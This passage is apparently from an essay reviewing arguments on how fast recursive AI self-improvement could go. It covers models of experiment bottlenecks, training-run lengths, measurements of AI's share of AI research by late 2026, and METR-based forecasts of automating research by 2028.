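In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) built a model in which a more intelligent agent chooses better ideas to test but can't speed up the tests. If one idea in ten is useful, an agent that picks a useful idea 90 percent of the time, and otherwise guesses, succeeds in 91 percent of its tests. An agent that does so 10 percent of the time succeeds in 19 percent. The first agent is only 4.8 times as fast, and it would never be more than 9 times as fast, however rare useful ideas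 became. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose a useful idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they took a hundredth as long.

This is the most exact version of the objection, but its conclusion follows largely from the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. Yudkowsky had argued against Chollet that fast thinkers would choose experiments that finish sooner. Luuk also accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

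Ord compared how long different kinds of self-improvement take. Replacing the machines that print chips can take decades, developing better training methods takes months, and an AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. He expects the quickest kind to run out of improvements soon if the AI itself stays the same, and he doubts that the slower kinds can be sped up without limit. He finds it plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over the work from people, settle at a fast but constant exponential rate, and finally level off.

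Progress could still be very fast. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs for leading models can take three months or more. If they stayed at three months and each new model were twice as capable as the last, capability would increase 16-fold in a year and about a thousandfold in two and a half years. Bostrom would call that a moderate takeoff. Slow training runs are therefore a good objection to a takeoff in days, but a much weaker one to a takeoff in years. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could also keep improving a model after its main training, but admit that nobody knows how far this would go.

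The two sides now agree more about whether growth would last than their conclusions suggest. Chan and colleagues write that r must eventually drop below 1, because AI will reach physical and computational limits. Ord writes that progress might stop well short of the greatest possible intelligence, for example at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. He also shows that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of data whether growth will continue toward infinity. Thorstad had similarly criticized Chalmers for relying on one example from the early history of computing, the difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Neither side has a good estimate of how much progress would come before the slowdown.

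### What AI did for AI research in 2026

By late 2026, researchers no longer had to rely only on evidence from chips, chess and human evolution. AI was doing part of the work of improving AI, and companies had begun to publish measurements.

Anthropic has measured how much of its own work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

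These numbers support Yudkowsky's claim that an AI could work on its own design, but they don't show how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 35 percent faster. OpenAI's GPT-6 still couldn't complete some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days. Chollet and Thorstad would expect the hardest tasks to become the bottleneck.

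Other results bear on Walsh's doubt that a machine could improve the way it learns. According to Chan and colleagues, AI working on its own has found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did, and in some situations it is better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. An automated system also came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference.

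None of these results is an improvement to an AI's own learning algorithm, so they address only part of Walsh's doubt. Workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, and Chan and colleagues warn that success on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive in practice. The results also don't show whether progress would accelerate once AI did most of the research.

The forecast that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 is based on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. Chan and colleagues explain that this length at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. They extended the faster trend to 2028.

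This forecast meets part of Yudkowsky's request, because readers will soon be able to check it. It is mostly about when AI could take over the research. Even if the date is accurate, it would not establish whether r is above 1 afterwards, or for how long.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models how shortages of human labor and of computing power for experiments, training and running AI could each weaken self-improvement. Chan and colleagues cite its threshold, at which AI would keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labor or computing power for training. They conclude that AI had not yet raised productivity enough to reach this threshold, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

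To measure r and the bottlenecks better, researchers would need to know how AI companies divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Most of this information is available only to the companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report it. Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers should also run experiments designed to answer these questions, because the historical data can't separate the effect of better ideas from the effect of more computers.
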